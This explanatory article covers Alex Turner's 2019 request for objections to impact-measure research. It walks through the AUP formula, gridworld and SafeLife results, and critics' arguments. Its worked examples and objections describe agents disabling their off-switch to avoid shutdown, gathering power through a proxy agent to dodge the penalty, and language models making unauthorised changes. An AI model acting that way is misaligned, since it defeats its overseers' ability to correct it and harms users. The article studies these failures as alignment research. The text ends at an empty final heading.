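# Alex Turner's 2019 request for objections to impact measures research

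## Impact measures, attainable utility preservation and the question Turner asked

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI system's action changes its surroundings. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to use this score as a penalty so that a system with a badly written goal does little damage while pursuing it. Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, designed one impact measure in the summer of 2018 and named it attainable utility preservation (AUP). On 10 April 2019, shortly after winning a grant for his research, he asked readers of two connected web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, for the best reasons to think that work on impact measures would achieve little.

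### Side effects and the case for a penalty

The usual example of a side effect is a robot breaking a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest way. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change an AI system causes while pursuing its task that the task did not call for. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance.

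Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty on "change to the environment". They thought one penalty might serve many tasks, because side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture). They also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the world already reflects, to some extent, what people want.

Impact measures are attractive because they leave the designer less to get right. A goal that stays safe in every circumstance has to cover everything people care about. With a working impact penalty, a rough goal might be enough, because an agent pursuing slightly the wrong thing would do little damage and the designer could still notice the mistake and correct it. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the aim as optimising one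 objective while keeping the ability to pursue others.

Researchers have since found side effects in ordinary office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user wanted only a reply to a customer. Much of that figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the model guessed when it should have asked. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change.

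### The AUP formula

"Change" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues considered measuring the distance between the world's present and starting states, but saw that an agent penalized for this distance would resist every change, including those made by people. Comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had stayed passive fixes that problem, but someone still has to choose which differences count and how much.

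Turner's proposal was to measure something else, namely how well the agent could do at other goals. Take a housekeeping agent whose reward is for vacuuming. If it topples the table to clean underneath, it becomes less able to lay the table. If it happens to switch on a stove burner, it becomes able to make an omelette sooner. Neither event matters for vacuuming, yet each shifts what the agent could achieve if it had a different goal. AUP adds up those shifts and subtracts them from the reward:

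Score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] ÷ Scale(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward. Each Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable value of one auxiliary goal, meaning the total reward the agent could collect for that goal, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as it could. The agent only estimates these values and never pursues the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars take the absolute difference, so a gain of 3 and a loss of 3 count the same, and Σ sums over all the auxiliary goals.

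Scale(s) turns the sum into a proportion. A natural choice is the total attainable value of the auxiliary goals under inaction. An agent that shuts itself down loses all of that value, so shutting down carries a penalty of 1. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much task reward is needed to offset a penalty of 1. The February 2019 draft replaces λ with a number N in the denominator, so a larger N means a lighter penalty. Its default of N = 150 corresponds to a λ of about 0.67.

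The auxiliary goals do not have to be related to what people want. In the 2019 tests, they were 30 reward functions that each assigned random numbers to the states of a small grid. Turner and colleagues say such goals could work because of opportunity cost. In their explanation, time or material that an agent uses for one goal is no longer available for many others, so a drastic action tends to disturb even goals that nobody chose carefully. They say that impact in this sense concerns what an agent can do in the environment, not the environment's state, a distinction that others later disputed.

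In an invented example, an agent has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it earns no task reward, and the two goals remain worth 10 and 6. Their sum, 16, is the scale. The agent can also follow a careful plan, or it can disable its off-switch and finish the task without risk of interruption.

| Option | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Penalty | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
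| Careful plan | 0.8 | 10 and 5 | 1 ÷ 16 = 0.0625 | 0.7375 |
| Disable the off-switch | 1.0 | 18 and 12 | (8 + 6) ÷ 16 = 0.875 | 0.125 |

On task reward alone the agent would disable the switch. With the penalty, the careful plan wins easily.

With these numbers, the careful plan wins for any λ between about 0.25 and 12.8. Below that range, the penalty is too light and disabling the switch wins again. Above it, even the careful plan scores less than zero, and the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it step by step until the agent does something useful. Here the agent would adopt the careful plan long before λ was low enough for it to disable the switch. A fixed ban on large changes would be too blunt, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with an omelette. Making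 one requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. With a well-chosen weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

The formula penalises gains in an agent's ability to achieve things as well as losses. An agent that has escaped shutdown, or has seized a large stock of resources, is better placed for almost any goal, and a measure that ignores gains will miss those actions. In the example, disabling the off-switch lowers neither auxiliary value, so if the formula counted only losses, that option would carry no penalty and would win by 1.0 to 0.7375. Counting gains also penalises harmless improvements. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising increases as well as decreases can get in the way of desirable change more than penalising decreases alone.

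### Relative reachability and the gridworld tests

Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her co-authors had already proposed a rival measure, relative reachability. It averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing, and counts states that have become easier to reach as zero. AUP can reproduce this as a special case when it has one auxiliary goal per state, each rewarding arrival in that state, and counts only decreases in attainable utility.

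In February 2019 Turner and colleagues compared the two measures, along with an agent with no penalty, on five gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time. In each room, the agent earned a reward of 1 for finishing the task. If it caused the side effect the room was built to test, the experimenters deducted 2 from its performance, but the agent could not see this deduction.

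| Task | What the agent should not do | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Push a box irretrievably into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Dog | Bump into a pacing dog | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Survival | Disable its off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Conveyor | Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sushi | Stop a person from eating sushi | Pass | Pass | Pass |

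Relative reachability failed Survival because avoiding shutdown makes no state harder to reach. It also failed Conveyor, in which the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The version tested compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, and in that world the vase is broken. The intact vase therefore counted as a deviation at every later step, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the rescue incurs a penalty only once.

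AUP's success on all five tasks is weaker evidence for auxiliary goals than it looks, because two other design choices affected the results. A variant of AUP that counted only decreases also failed Survival, and a variant with the never-acted baseline also failed Conveyor. Turner and colleagues inferred that relative reachability with AUP's versions of these two choices would probably pass all five tasks. A March 2019 revision by Krakovna and colleagues supports much of this. With the step-by-step baseline, the two measures did equally well on their box, vase and sushi tasks. In the off-switch task, where they had no results for that baseline, relative reachability left the switch alone when it counted increases as well as decreases.

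AUP also used a simulator to compare outcomes nine steps ahead. A version without one, which compared single steps, failed Survival. The shutdown came two turns into the episode, so a one-step comparison could not detect the effect of disabling the switch. That version avoided disabling the switch only when the penalty was so heavy that finishing the level was no longer worthwhile.

The rooms were very simple. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes such gridworlds as a handful of preset levels, each with one immediate side effect. Anyone judging AUP in April 2019 had only this kind of experiment to rely on. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random auxiliary goal.

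AUP has stayed in use as a component of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The resulting penalty ranks fourth of five objectives in strict order of priority, below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and above the task itself. The paper's results are theorems, which do not test whether the penalty matches what people would regard as a large impact.

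### The grant and the question

Turner's question grew out of a funding decision. In *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund that supports work on the long-run future of humanity, announced 21 grants totalling $875,150. It gave Turner $30,000 towards a thesis on mild optimisation, which means designing an agent to pursue its goal with limited force, and on corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. Turner wrote in his application that AUP went "a long way" towards defining impact and towards building an agent that limits it. His test case was an AI system built to make paperclips, which would make only a few thousand if the limit worked.

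Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, admired how Turner worked and called it a great example for others to follow. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked publicly what he should study, and started on open problems long before finishing the reading that people usually treat as a prerequisite. He wrote his hypotheses down clearly and sought criticism early.

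Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and that a variety of other researchers had told him they agreed. He worried that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches and bring "somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field. He asked readers to treat it as an endorsement of Turner's process only. But he had not studied the area closely enough to put much weight on his own view, and researchers he trusted were excited about the work. Without their support, he said, he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large.

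Habryka did not say which assumptions he found dubious or why he thought progress was unlikely, and he did not name the researchers who shared his doubts. Turner quoted the passage on LessWrong under the title "Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?" and asked for "the intuitions, experience, and facts which inform this pessimism". He promised to use his own replies only for clarification.

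Turner distinguished two possible reasons for pessimism. The problem of measuring impact might be intractable, or even a full solution might not be very useful. These objections call for different kinds of answer. A better formula, or a successful experiment in a richer environment, would be evidence against intractability, but it would not answer someone who thinks that a low-impact agent is no help in the situations that are dangerous.

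Turner started the list with the objections he could think of in five minutes and added a long passage from Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei and colleagues on the 2016 paper. About half a dozen readers then answered, including Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong. One reader supplied a passage by Rohin Shah, who edited a widely read newsletter on alignment research. Krakovna also answered, although most of the objections applied to her own measure as much as to Turner's. She sorted her concerns by how much each worried her.

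## Objections that impact cannot be measured in the real world

### Irrelevant factors

Krakovna's greatest worry was that most differences between two states of the real world don't matter to anyone. Every action shifts waste heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. She expected these differences to dominate any value-agnostic impact measure, meaning one that uses no information about what humans care about. AUP with random auxiliary goals is one such measure, and she thought the goals "would mostly end up rewarding specific configurations of air molecules".

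An impact measure based on random goals could miss a broken vase if the agent's description of the room includes enough irrelevant detail. Suppose the description records whether the vase is whole and whether each of 20 patches of air is warm or cool. The air then has just over a million possible arrangements (2 to the power of 20), and a random goal gives each combination of air and vase its own reward between 0 and 1. Two air arrangements picked at random differ in reward by a third on average. But if the air varies randomly, breaking the vase changes the expected reward by only about 0.0003, because the million random rewards average out to nearly the same value whether the vase is whole or broken. An agent that could control the air would lose even less, since it could find an arrangement with a reward near 1 in either case. The 2019 gridworlds had only dozens of states and little irrelevant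 detail, so they could not reveal this problem.

Krakovna considered an agent that cannot perceive air molecules and so, like people, would treat all their arrangements alike. She pointed out that poisonous gas is also hard to perceive, and people would want the agent to notice it. She thought it would be difficult to filter out irrelevant factors automatically, so a measure might not be able to be both useful and truly value-agnostic.

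She did not think this was fatal. In her view, a measure may draw on human preferences as long as it is easier to build than full value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want in general. She cited a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from the state the world is in when the agent starts acting. If a room is full of intact vases, people have probably been taking care not to break them. A designer could also choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of things people care about, and hope that protecting those would protect the rest.

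In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) also concluded that a measure has to rest on what people care about, and that describing the world in terms of large objects is not enough. In an example they take from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

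Naiff and Goel gave several reasons why learning what counts as impact should still be easier than learning values. The measure has to be accurate mainly for small impacts, because the agent is supposed to have only small impacts, and an overestimate makes the agent less useful but not dangerous. Proxies are often good enough. For example, the Moon's disappearance would be a sign of trouble even to someone who does not value the Moon for itself. People who disagree about what is good may also agree about how large an impact is, as Naiff and Goel thought Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was impactful. These reasons are plausible, but Naiff and Goel offered no experiment to support them.

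### Butterfly effects and consequences without end

Some unpredictable effects matter a great deal to people, so filtering out irrelevant detail does not remove them. Krakovna gave the example of taking a different route to work, which may change who is later born. If a measure counts such butterfly effects, every action has a large impact and the penalty rules out everything. She suggested that people avoid this problem by holding each other responsible only for what is easy to predict. A pedestrian who causes an accident by walking into a busy street bears some blame for it, but not for a brick that falls from a building. An AI system that followed the same rule might cause butterfly effects on purpose, because anything it achieved through them would not be penalized.

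The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, though this would clearly make the agent less useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, rejected this because an agent needs good predictions to avoid doing harm. They also doubted that a coarser description of the world would help, because chaotic effects can show up in coarse features such as the weather, and an advanced system might revise its own description. They argued that in a chaotic environment, the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight is too small to prevent real damage. The problem is most serious where ordinary actions such as moving have chaotic effects, and less so where only rare actions such as firing a weapon do, since the agent seldom needs them.

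Lindner and colleagues saw more promise in comparing probabilities, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Current measures compare one course of events with another, and in a chaotic world any two courses soon diverge. A measure could instead compare how likely each outcome is with and without the agent's action, averaging over every disturbance the agent did not cause. A robot's walk across a car park may change which storms form next year, but if it leaves the chance of a hurricane the same, it adds nothing to the penalty. Deliberately steering air currents to produce a hurricane would raise that chance and incur a penalty. This approach would address both halves of Krakovna's dilemma, provided outside disturbances far outweigh the effects of ordinary actions. Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built such a measure.

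Krakovna was less troubled that no action, including doing nothing, can be undone in a chaotic world. An agent can keep its options open even if it can never restore an exact earlier state. Breaking a vase makes a goal that rewards vases harder to achieve, regardless of chaotic effects on things like the weather. She expected chaos to cause no difficulty once the auxiliary goals concerned things that matter.

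Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, argued that a choice's apparent impact can change as later consequences unfold. Suppose a robot leaves a vase unbroken, which seems a low-impact choice. If someone later hits their head on the vase and dies, the choice looks very significant. But if that person would otherwise have become the next Hitler, history continues much as before and the impact looks low again. Turchin concluded that the real impact of an event depends on all its consequences "until the end of eternity", judged by human values, and that measuring impact is therefore the same task as alignment.

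Turner asked him what people do mentally when they call something impactful. People make such judgements every day without forecasting the endless future, so a usable concept of impact cannot require that forecast. AUP does not need one either, because it estimates at the moment of action what the agent could achieve, and discounts later rewards. In Turner's 2020 experiments, each further step reduced a reward's weight by 3%, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 5% of its value. Discounting keeps the calculation finite, but it also gives little weight to harm that arrives late. Naiff and Goel note that moral philosophers face the same difficulty with remote consequences, so it is a weak reason to single out impact measures. Turchin's claim about values does not depend on this difficulty.

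### Does choosing a representation already require value learning?

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that impact measures may be redundant. Any computer doing important work alters the weather by giving off heat, and it also changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. An impact measure therefore needs a state representation, a way of describing the world, that captures the differences that matter. Filan suspected that this representation would have to be very close to the one people use when they judge how good a situation is. Building it would then take about as much human input as value learning, so "one could just do value learning" instead. He described this as more an impression than a belief.

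A contributor who posts as Vaniver had drawn a similar lesson from relative reachability, which showed him how much the choice of representation depends on human values. He took this as a reason to continue the research. Asking people how two situations differ, instead of which is better, might be another way to teach an AI system which distinctions matter. The last step of Filan's argument also depends on how much human input each task needs. If Krakovna is right that measuring impact requires less, a measure could be worth building even though it is not value-agnostic.

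### Turner's reply that AUP is "not about state"

Turner replied on LessWrong that his critics wrongly treated impact as a change in the state of the world, whereas AUP measures a change in what the agent is able to do. He compared AUP to a calculator, whose output depends on the physical state of the solar system even though the calculation is not about the solar system. In the real-world version he had proposed, the auxiliary goals would score sequences of the agent's own actions and observations, so nobody would have to specify what the world contains. The commenter TheMajor explained why arbitrary goals might be enough. Seizing resources or shutting down changes the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, so both count as large impacts even if the goals are nonsense.

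To show how AUP differs from relative reachability, Turner imagined a person in a room with two options. The person can paint part of the wall yellow, which is possible only now and can't be undone in any reasonable time, or wreck the surroundings, which will always be possible. Every state reachable without painting has a bare wall, so painting puts all of those states out of reach. Wrecking the surroundings leaves the wrecked states reachable, as they were before. Relative reachability therefore rates painting as the bigger impact, which is absurd. AUP need not do so, even with random goals. If an auxiliary goal assigns low value to yellow pixels, the agent can look at another part of the room, so the paint hardly affects what it can achieve.

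Turner's other test case had a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her worry about air molecules did not apply to it, since the goal is not random. Ordinary butterfly effects, such as changes in who is born next century, would hardly matter either, because they have little bearing on whether the agent stays on today. But the same is true of most side effects, such as a broken vase, so the penalty falls mainly on gaining or losing the ability to survive.

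Filan made this point more generally. He wrote that the choice of auxiliary goals in effect defines a representation, and that if this representation is too far from the one humans care about, the measure will either forbid every realistic action or fail to penalise unwanted ones. Turner asked whether he had a central example in mind, and Filan said no. Filan and Krakovna also thought "impact measure" was a confusing name for AUP if it did not limit effects on the world. Turner answered that its purpose was to limit the agent's impact on people, in the sense of how big a deal an event is to them.

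Shah cleared up part of the dispute by separating the theory of attainable utility from the AUP method. According to the theory, an event has an impact on someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. The method has no access to those wants, so it uses auxiliary goals as a substitute. Many of Turner's claims were about the theory, and showing that the theory describes human intuitions well does not show that the substitute goals work.

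Shah still thought AUP and relative reachability were more alike than Turner did. He said the same arguments would support a version of relative reachability that penalised gains as well as losses. After talking to Turner outside the forum, he accepted that AUP would penalise an ordinary irreversible act, such as painting a wall, much less than relative reachability would, because most goals concern only some aspects of the world. But relative reachability could gain the same advantage by comparing selected features instead of whole states. He also told Krakovna that the AUP penalty certainly depends on the state. He understood Turner to mean that one can describe the penalty's main effects, such as discouraging an agent from acquiring resources, without referring to particular states.

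Krakovna then worked out when an impact measure is representation-invariant, meaning that it gives the same result under every acceptable representation. She counted a representation as acceptable if it separates any two states with different true rewards, or different value to people. Suppose people care whether a room contains a vase but not about its colour. The coarsest acceptable representation records only whether there is a vase. An auxiliary goal defined on it rewards green and blue vases equally, so adding colour to the description doesn't change the penalty. A random goal defined on the finer description may reward green and blue vases differently, which would change the penalty. She concluded that AUP is invariant exactly when its goals are defined on the coarsest acceptable representation, and that the same holds for relative reachability if it can count sets of states. Finding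 that representation requires knowing which differences people care about, so her result makes Filan's objection precise.

Turner returned to the argument that October in an illustrated essay, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). He pointed out that jumbling stars nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but matter to no one. A commenter, riceissa, objected that an AI system would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure impact in his sense. Another, Matthew Barnett, replied that small errors in auxiliary goals should be much less dangerous than small errors in the goal an agent pursues. Turner said the theory only described human judgements, and the design he favoured would not need value learning. In a later comment he conceded that the formal definitions were not good enough to use directly as an AI system's objective. For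 example, a system that preserved a driver's own estimate of their prospects would have a reason to distract them from noticing that they were heading for a cliff.

### The SafeLife experiments

Krakovna had suggested settling some of this by trying impact measures on something richer than gridworlds, such as Atari games. The main trial used SafeLife, a set of test environments where cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. As in the Game of Life, simple patterns can develop chaotically. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the environments, said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues reported the first such attempt with AUP in 2020.

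Their agent moved around levels with billions of possible states, creating or destroying cells. It earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The levels also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score was the distance between where the green cells were at the end of an episode and where they would have been without the agent.

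Learning random goals over such a large space would have taken far too long, so the experimenters let the agent act randomly for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how attainable the goal was from different situations, then another 3.9 million learning the task under a gradually increasing penalty. For comparison, the experimenters trained another agent with the same algorithm but no penalty.

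| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A single goal, not chosen for its content, reduced side effects on all four tasks. This is evidence against the view that AUP could work only in tiny worlds. A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state protected green cells better than AUP on two of the static tasks, but earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward. That supports Turner's claim that counting changes in the world is a poor way to measure impact.

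Purely random goals produced weaker results. When the experimenters replaced the trained network with a random weighting of a low-resolution image, AUP reduced side effects only slightly on three tasks, although it cut them by 48% on the task with random yellow cells. Compressing the observations seems to have done some of the filtering that Krakovna thought would be difficult to automate, without human input. It is unclear whether compression would keep what matters to people in a less orderly world. The experimenters were also surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and they could not explain why.

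The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. In a separate test on one task, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but AUP did better than no penalty even when every episode used a new level. Turner and colleagues had not tried AUP where the agent lacks a full view of its situation, or where doing nothing is not an option. The tasks measured damage to green patterns, not attempts to gain power, so they provide no evidence on the behaviour that matters most in Turner's argument. They also did not test whether a skilled forecaster would exploit butterfly effects.

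### What the reviews of 2021 and 2023 still counted as unsolved

The choice of baseline was one open problem. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, but a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues also described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets the wind blow over a vase. AUP's step-by-step baseline penalises the agent once for opening the door, but then gives it no reason to close it. A baseline in which the agent had never acted does give it a reason, but also causes the failure seen in the Conveyor gridworld. Lindner and colleagues found no baseline that allowed the agent to undo effects when this was desirable without also allowing it when it was not.

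They used the example of a chemical plant to show why size alone is a poor guide to harm. A penalty on the total mass of waste would favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, and no penalty weight corrects this. AUP could do better with auxiliary goals that reflect the difference between toxic and harmless waste, but how to specify those goals was still an open problem in 2021.

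Measuring the agent's own abilities also creates a loophole, which Naiff and Goel discussed in 2023, drawing on work by Armstrong. An agent can build a second agent outside its control and let that agent gather power. The penalty may stay small because the first agent's abilities need not increase. A measure based on features of the world would not distinguish between the two agents, so Turner's move away from the world's state is a disadvantage here. Naiff and Goel also worried that an agent's idea of low impact could drift away from people's as it learned more about the world, or that it might alter its own model until its actions appeared harmless. They found little research on either problem.

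*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe completely. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept the form of AUP's penalty but replaced attainable values with scores from chosen overseers, such as smaller AI models. The difficulty then becomes choosing overseers whose scores reflect what matters.

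## Objections that a working measure would help little

Even a formula that measured impact perfectly might do little for alignment, though it would settle the disputes about air molecules and representations. Turner gave this as a separate reason for pessimism, and most of the list he wrote in five minutes falls under it.

### Turner's own list

Several items on Turner's list concern problems that an impact measure would leave unsolved. Knowing how to measure impact probably wouldn't help researchers give an AI system the right values. Nor would it explain embedded agency, or how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Turner also thought it unclear how impact measures would help people get from the arrival of powerful AI to a good and stable future.

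Other objections concern the extra work and expense. A developer who uses AUP has to write extra code, pay for extra computing and, if the penalty starts heavy and is reduced in steps, train for longer. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal alone took up about a fifth of the agent's training steps. Companies under competitive pressure have a reason to skip this work. Turner also suspected that it might be hard to get useful work out of low-impact agents, and that a measure might miss impactful actions unless the agent could predict nearly as well as a person.

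Turner's bleakest objection assumes a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it, which is where he thought impact measures would be most useful. Everyone with such a system would have to keep the penalty on, and the first person to set it too low, or remove it, "ends the game". If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that none of them did would be 36%. But this objection applies to any safety method that reduces performance and that users can switch off. It is a reason to prefer another method only if that method reduces performance less or is harder to remove.

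### Losing control without a large impact

The last objection came from Christiano, who doubted that AI would go wrong by having too much impact. People will want AI systems to negotiate, enforce agreements about dangerous technology, improve institutions and help build better-aligned AI, all of which is meant to change the world a great deal. In the scenario he treated as the default, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and faster, until people must rely on AI to achieve anything and can no longer choose the direction of change. He thought this was more likely to happen gradually, over months or years, than as a sudden disaster. He asked in what sense such an outcome involves more impact than the work people wanted done. If it doesn't, a penalty on impact can't distinguish between them.

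Christiano granted that low impact would be the right thing to ask for in one situation, where humanity had the technology to transform the world quickly, everyone had decided not to, and the remaining danger was doing it by accident. He thought this situation unlikely and unprecedented.

Turner had answered him in an earlier exchange, arguing that if each agent can change the world only by a small, bounded amount, events slow down and no single agent's sudden gain in capability takes people by surprise. With a good measure, the combined effect of agents acting together would not exceed the sum of their individual limits. He also hoped researchers could use low-impact systems as oracles, which answer technical questions and do little else, to work on the rest of alignment. He admitted that using the oracles would not itself be low-impact without some further safeguard.

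The point about sums is weaker than it looks, because a million agents, each limited to a millionth of some dangerous total, can reach that total together, and the AUP formula doesn't account for how many other agents are running. Turner doesn't seem to have thought he had answered the argument, since he put it on his list and repeated it in 2020 as a reason to doubt that impact measures would restrain advanced AI.

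### Ordinary work, wrong goals and Shah's three-way conflict

Wei Dai thought that what counts as a bad side effect in the real world was probably too complex to capture easily. He read AUP as aiming only to avoid catastrophe. An AI system safe only in that sense is unfit for inventing a better widget or making someone more successful, because it could still do harm short of catastrophe. Its owners would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where lesser damage may be worth accepting. Dai added that researchers often don't make clear which of these two standards they are aiming for, which confuses strategists and policymakers too. In SafeLife, AUP reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, which is consistent with his worry.

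Vaniver objected that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts don't rely on each other. Solving impact first didn't seem to him to bring alignment any closer, because the penalty works only if the agent's goal is also right. When a reader asked why a correct penalty wouldn't be enough, he replied that if the goal dramatically overvalues some option, the agent will accept a large, correctly measured penalty for a gain that isn't there. He still liked low impact as a habit of mind, comparing it to politeness and to walking on pavements without startling the birds, and he thought someone who had solved alignment would probably use an impact measure in the solution.

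The invented agent from earlier can follow a careful plan (reward 0.8, penalty 0.0625) or disable its off-switch (reward 1.0, penalty 0.875). If the designer's reward function wrongly records 3.0 for disabling the switch, that option scores 2.125 at λ = 1 and the careful plan scores 0.7375, so the agent disables the switch even though the penalty is exactly right. The careful plan now wins only when λ is between about 2.7 and 12.8, whereas with the correct reward the lower limit was about 0.25. A designer who starts with a heavy penalty and gradually lowers it would still reach the careful plan first, so in this case the problem Vaniver raised reduces the margin for error but doesn't eliminate it.

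Rohin Shah wrote in March 2019 that it would be hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophe) and useful all at once, and that existing proposals focused on the first two and barely addressed the third. In Turner's later thread, he predicted that Turner's measure, AUP, would block most interesting plans, and that loosening it enough to allow them would also allow catastrophic ones.

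Suppose the careful plan's penalty in the example rises to 0.5, because useful work also changes what the agent can do, while the mistaken reward stays at 3.0. The careful plan then beats doing nothing only when λ is below 1.6, and beats disabling the switch only when λ is above about 5.9, so no value of λ makes the agent choose it. As the designer lowers λ, the agent does nothing until λ reaches about 3.4, and then it disables the switch.

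The SafeLife results are mild evidence against Shah's objection, since the AUP agent lost noticeable reward on only one of four tasks. But none of the plans available in SafeLife were catastrophic. The conflict Shah described is also weaker if an impact measure is allowed to use information about human values, as Krakovna was willing to allow.

### Mild optimisation as an alternative

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in his answer that he disliked giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other and hoping they would set it near the safe end. He preferred a method where a system that departs from what its users mean is plainly worse at its job. Overman and Bayati, who borrowed AUP's penalty for their oversight method, later automated this setting so that the system becomes more cautious after each observed failure.

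Demski conceded that mild optimisation has the slider problem too. He still preferred it because an AUP agent searches as hard as it can for the highest score, and that score only approximates what people want. When a penalty rules out one bad plan, a strong search tends to find the nearest bad plan that the penalty misses, such as building a second agent to hold power on the first one's behalf. Demski thought this was reason for concern even when nobody could name a specific flaw in the measure. A slightly wrong penalty might even make the agent's objective worse.

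Mild optimisation limits how hard an agent searches for the best action. Demski's example was quantilization, where the agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might plausibly take. If people would take some disastrous action one time in a thousand, such an agent takes it at most one time in a hundred. The guarantee therefore depends on how rarely people would take disastrous actions. Demski acknowledged that a mild optimiser could cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one, but he thought negligence was the more tractable problem. In his view, neither method makes an AI system do what people want, and impact measures would still be desirable as a backup if nothing better turned up.

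### What an impact measure could be for

Matthew Barnett suspected that some critics faulted impact measures for failing to do things nobody had designed them to do. He described four possible uses but did not endorse the field as especially tractable or important.

Barnett discussed four possible uses for an impact measure. The first was to restrain an AI system that is still learning what people value. The system might start with laundry and dishes, and its designers would relax the penalty as its evidence about those values improved, until it could be trusted to run a company. The second was as a precaution during training, when a developer may not know what goals a model has picked up. The finished product would have no penalty. The third was to limit AI systems built for one narrow job, including oracles. Barnett considered this use the most prominent in the debate, but he had doubts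 about it because a low-impact system might not be able to compete with systems that had no penalty. Fourth, studying impact might clear up confusion about related ideas, even if nobody ever deployed a measure.

By 2020, Turner was saying openly that he had no good explanation of how impact measures would scale to very advanced AI, or of how everyone could be brought to use them. He shared the pessimists' doubts about the application but still thought the research was worthwhile, because it kept producing results that surprised him. He argued that if one random auxiliary goal could prevent most side effects in some SafeLife tasks, the standard understanding of such environments was missing something.

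Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was also hopeful for indirect reasons. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* he adapted AUP's penalty to check whether an AI system serves different values equally well. AUP averages the sizes of the changes across goals, while Hubinger's version distinguishes gains from losses and measures how much the changes vary between goals, so a system that helps every goal by the same amount scores zero.

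### The power-seeking theorems

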